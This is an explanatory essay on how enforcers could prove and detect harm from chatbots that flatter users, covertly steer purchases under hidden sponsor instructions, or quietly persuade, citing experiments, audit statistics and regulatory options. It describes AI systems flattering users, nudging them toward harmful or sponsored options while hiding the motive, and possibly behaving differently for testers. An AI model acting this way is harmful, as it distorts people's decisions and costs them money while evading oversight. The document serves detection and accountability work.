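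In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

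Arizona could use these results to argue that flattery affects people's judgement and that users don't recognise it, which would support its claim that OpenAI left out a material fact. The results would not prove that anyone lost anything, because the experiment recorded intentions on a questionnaire and did not follow the relationships afterwards. OpenAI could also object that the comparison chatbot criticised people, so part of the gap may come from criticism making them more contrite. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

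Warning labels don't seem to protect people much from a chatbot's flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less, but the banner had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. An enforcer who wins a case about flattery should therefore ask for changes to the model as well as a label. It might work better to send people a message afterwards urging them to reconsider a decision, but this experiment did not test that.

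### Hidden sales pitches

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot secretly promoted those books, compared with 26.8% when it listed them first but described them neutrally. Most of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot wrote. The persuasive chatbot rarely made up facts. It praised the sponsored books at length and described the others flatly and with caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats were most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book.

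A lawyer who reads one of these conversations may find nothing false in it. She would need many conversations to show that the chatbot kept finding fault with whichever books had no sponsor. That pattern is convincing in the experiment because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest. A real sponsor may have a good product, and the company that runs the chatbot will say that the chatbot recommends the product on merit.

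The experiment is strong evidence that a secret instruction can change what people choose. It cannot show that a particular company gave one, or which book would have been best for each reader.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people faced imaginary decisions about money or personal problems. For each decision, the researchers set in advance one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that were excessive or didn't exist. In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. Yet 86.8% of those who used the manipulative assistant for financial decisions called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

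Another version of the assistant also had a list of established psychological tactics, and it did no better, at 59.6%. An investigator therefore need not find such a list, because a hidden aim can be enough. The study would be easy to attack in court, though, because the sample was small and the money was imaginary. The paper's abstract also gives different figures for the main financial comparison, 62.3% and 35.8%, and an opposing lawyer would question the discrepancy.

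### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A company accused of steering could cite a much larger experiment with more reassuring results, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

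Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. It shifted a hypothetical yes-or-no vote by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved views about ten times as much and shifted the same vote by 21 points. Participants became slightly suspicious of the covert version. Their ratings of whether it was trying to persuade them rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and they were a little less willing to keep using it.

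The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A shopping assistant has more opportunity because the user raises the subject and the whole conversation is about what to buy. The e-book experiment is therefore a better guide to the kettle case. But its participants were also in a paid study, and a judge could reasonably suspect that the effect would be smaller in ordinary life.

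The covert chatbot also relied on an instruction alone, whereas a determined company could train its model to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions by up to 27%. Where either method made models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate. That could help an enforcer, because it is easier to prove that a statement is false than that it is slanted.

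### Grading the advice

Accuracy tests are simpler because they don't need to measure anyone's behaviour. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked 228 answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%.

One test question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The figure was deliberately wrong, as the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. The answers would be good evidence in court because anyone can look up the limit, but they would not show how many real savers asked such a question or followed the advice.

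The overall scores would be less useful. They combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so ChatGPT's score of 64% doesn't mean it was wrong 36% of the time. Some of the marking also depended on judgement. For example, Which? considered it risky to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job, as Gemini suggested, but another adviser might defend that advice.

Which? ran another test in 2026, with 15 questions about personal finance and slightly different marking criteria. Five tools scored between 60% and 68%, and Perplexity, the best performer in the earlier test, tied for last. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with ChatGPT's search tool switched on.

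Google has a point about the sample. If a chatbot answered 9 of 15 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. A larger test would narrow that range, but people would still have to agree on which questions to ask, which settings to use and what counts as good advice. Courts face a similar problem when patients sue doctors, and usually ask whether a competent doctor could have given the advice. A minimum standard like this would be easier to apply to a chatbot than a score out of 100.

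Even a good accuracy test could miss steering. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling models to include advertising in their answers lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

### One buyer in six

Suppose ten million people each ask an assistant for one purchase recommendation. If the assistant didn't steer them, 20% would buy a sponsor's product. A secret instruction raises this to 24%, and each diverted buyer pays $15 more than she otherwise would have. The instruction diverts 400,000 purchases and costs buyers $6 million.

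A representative who can prove both percentages and the price difference has proved the group's loss. But 2.4 million people bought the product, and two million of them would have bought it anyway. The probability of causation is the chance that a given person's bad outcome was due to the conduct complained of. If steering only ever pushes people towards the product, that probability for a typical buyer is

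$$\frac{24-20}{24}=\frac{1}{6}\approx 17\%.$$

Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. None of the 2.4 million buyers could prove this with these figures alone, although the company certainly cost 400,000 of them $15 each. A court could instead divide the $6 million among all the buyers, who would get $2.50 each. Buyers who lost nothing would receive $5 million of that, and those who lost $15 would get back a sixth of their loss.

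For one buyer to prove her claim from the percentages alone, steering would have to more than double the sponsor's share. If $b$ is the share without steering and $s$ the share with it, she needs

$$\frac{s-b}{s}>\frac{1}{2},\quad\text{which means}\quad s>2b.$$

If 20% of people buy a product without being steered to it, more than 40% of steered people would have to buy it before steering was the more likely cause of any one purchase. At exactly 40%, half of the buyers would have bought the product anyway, so the odds would be even. In 1995 a US appeals court used the same arithmetic in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and they lost.

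In the e-book experiment, the openly enthusiastic chatbot passed this test. If the ordinary search page, where 22.4% chose a sponsored book, shows what people would have done without steering, the probability of causation was 63%. For the chatbot that hid its purpose, which persuaded 40.7%, the probability depends on the comparison: 45% against the search page, 34% against the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and 51% against picking at random. Lawyers would therefore argue about which baseline is right. The two sets of figures in Sabour and colleagues' paper also give results on opposite sides of 50%, at 54% and 43%.

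The 17% in the example is a minimum. Pushy recommendations may put some shoppers off, so the instruction might win over 600,000 people and drive away 200,000. The sponsor's share would still be 24%, but the instruction would have caused a quarter of the purchases. The figure is also an average. Among shoppers who asked for the cheapest model, steering might raise the sponsor's share from 5% to 15%, and each of them who bought the sponsor's product would have a 67% chance of having been diverted. With good chat logs, an expert might identify groups like this one, whose members could prove their claims individually.

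### Testing a chatbot from outside

Detecting the steering would be much easier than proving whom it affected. Suppose a tester's simulated shoppers always follow the assistant's advice, so its recommendations shift by the same four percentage points. The number of independent conversations she needs with each version of the assistant, steered and unsteered, is

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.20\times 0.80+0.24\times 0.76)}{0.04^2}\approx 1{,}680.$$

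The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Even at a dollar per conversation, she would spend only $3,360 to detect a $6 million loss. Much smaller tests can detect only strong steering. *Just Ask for a Table* used 100 trials per model in each experiment, which was enough for the large effects it studied. With samples of that size, a tester would reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 38%, but not a rise from 20% to 24%.

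Finding an unsteered version to compare is harder, because an outsider can't switch off the company's instruction. She could compare answers from before and after a sponsorship deal, if somebody had collected the earlier ones, but the company may have changed its model in the meantime. She could also use the version the company sells to software developers, which usually lacks the shopping assistant's instructions.

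However, the developer version may differ from the consumer website in other ways. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini on their consumer websites, and sent each question through the developer channel as soon as they had captured the website's answer. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini 15%. A company could fairly say that a test of the developer version tested a different product.

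The researchers also asked each question three times, and the answers from ChatGPT's consumer website varied widely. Two answers to the same question that each named five products would typically have only one or two in common. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.) One buyer's screenshot therefore proves little about what other people saw.

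One of the audit's findings could help with a deception case, although the audit did not look for secret sponsorship. When ChatGPT recommended products, it used phrases that expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. An enforcer could argue that this language leads users to expect an impartial choice.

Personalisation is another obstacle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser without logging in, so their results don't show what a regular customer would see. A tester could set up accounts with different histories and apparent incomes, but to measure steering she would need separate samples for each type of user. For ten types, she would need 33,600 conversations. The company might also recognise her accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.

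Even a clear slant in an assistant's recommendations doesn't show who caused it. Sellers try to influence chatbots by filling the web with material that favours their own products, so an assistant may recommend a product too often without any instruction from the company that runs it. Finding the cause requires evidence from inside that company.

### Evidence from inside

Chat logs donated by users show what a chatbot told real people, including anything it tailored to them. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, since many will already suspect something, so their logs are better for finding realistic test questions than for estimating how often steering happens. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used public collections of conversations this way but warned that the people in them were unusually interested in technology.

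An expert can also rerun logged conversations with a different instruction. This can help show what a chatbot would have said, but it is a poor guide to what the user would have done. Velez and colleagues reran their participants' early conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The predictions were fairly good: the third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the participants who had more of these conversations did not change their minds any more than the others.

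A whistleblower can reveal the instruction and explain why managers wanted it. That could settle whether the company or an outside seller caused a slant, and whether anyone meant to hide it. But she might not know how many purchases the slant diverted, and her account may need documents to back it up.

The company's own randomised tests could answer that question better than any other source. Technology companies often test a change on a random group of users and compare them with the rest. If the company in the example had applied its instruction to a random half of its ten million users, it could have measured the four-point effect to within about 0.05 points. The results would also cover real people's purchases, and would probably prove that managers knew what the instruction did.

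Such tests measure only what the company decided to record. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the flattering chatbots' replies roughly 9 to 15% higher, but they also became less willing to apologise. A test that recorded only user ratings would have favoured the flattering chatbots without detecting that change.

System prompts can prove simple steering, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that investigators should ask for training objectives too. Investigators also need version records, which show which model and instructions each user had on a given day. Without these, an expert can't tell whether an answer from March came before or after the company added the steering instruction. An enforcer may be able to demand all this material, and a European court can order a company to disclose some of it, but neither can recover logs that the company has deleted.

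### Looking for harm before anyone complains

Kim argues that reform should start with detection, and routine audits are the most direct way to do that. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require tests for flattery before a company releases a model. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders should be able to detect it.

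Audits could make ordinary penalties work. Suppose the company in the example gained the $6 million its buyers lost, and an annual audit had an 80% chance of catching it. If caught, it would have to repay the $6 million and pay an equal fine, for a total of $12 million. Its average penalty would then be $9.6 million, which is more than it gained.

False alarms would be the main harm to honest companies. If an auditor tests 100 products that a chatbot recommends fairly, she should expect about five to look suspicious by chance. Retesting those five would reduce false alarms to an average of one in every four such audits, but she would also miss more real steering. With about 2,780 conversations per version in each test, she would still have a 90% chance of catching the instruction in the example both times. A suspicious result should therefore lead to an investigation before any fine.

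A regulator could also give auditors the comparison they lack by requiring any company that takes commissions to leave the relevant instruction out for a random 1% of its users. In the example, about 100,000 people would then get unsteered advice, and auditors could use their purchases to estimate the total loss at between roughly $5.6 million and $6.4 million. The company would lose very little in sales. The requirement would not catch a company that also hid its commissions from the regulator, so auditors would still need to test from outside.

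Record-keeping duties involve a more difficult trade-off, because conversations with chatbots can be very private and a store of them would attract hackers. The regulator could limit the risk by requiring complete records of only a small random sample of conversations, plus a brief record of each paid recommendation, needed for refunds. With a sample of 5,000 conversations, an expert could estimate how often the assistant recommended the sponsor's product to within about 1.2 percentage points.

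The complete records would have to include the web pages behind each answer, because those pages change too. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' tests of the developer version of ChatGPT, the search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. An expert who reran the question a year later might get a different recommendation simply because the web had changed.

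Some checks don't require anyone outside the company to read conversations. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026 and found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. A regulator could ask the owner of a shopping assistant for similar counts of how often the assistant recommended each sponsor. Someone independent would have to check the counts, because the company would have a reason to misreport them.

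The European Union already requires some of the largest online services to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the EU classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, the first time it had done so for a chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a shop's own assistant could steer its customers without being subject to them.

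Researcher access has drawbacks too. Companies will worry about trade secrets, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that sellers could use published audits to learn how to get their products recommended. The regulator could reduce that risk by delaying publication of the most detailed results. It could also protect researchers who test chatbots in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid automated questioning. That protection would cost almost nothing and make private audits much easier.

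Whistleblower rewards cost the public little because the state pays only when a tip leads to money being collected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If the company in the example had to pay $6 million, a similar scheme would offer $600,000 to $1.8 million for exposing the instruction. That might persuade an engineer to risk her career, although officials would have to sort through tips from people with grudges or mistaken suspicions. Rewards would probably do much less to expose flattery, because a company's engineers may not know that their chatbot is leading people into bad decisions unless somebody makes them test for it.
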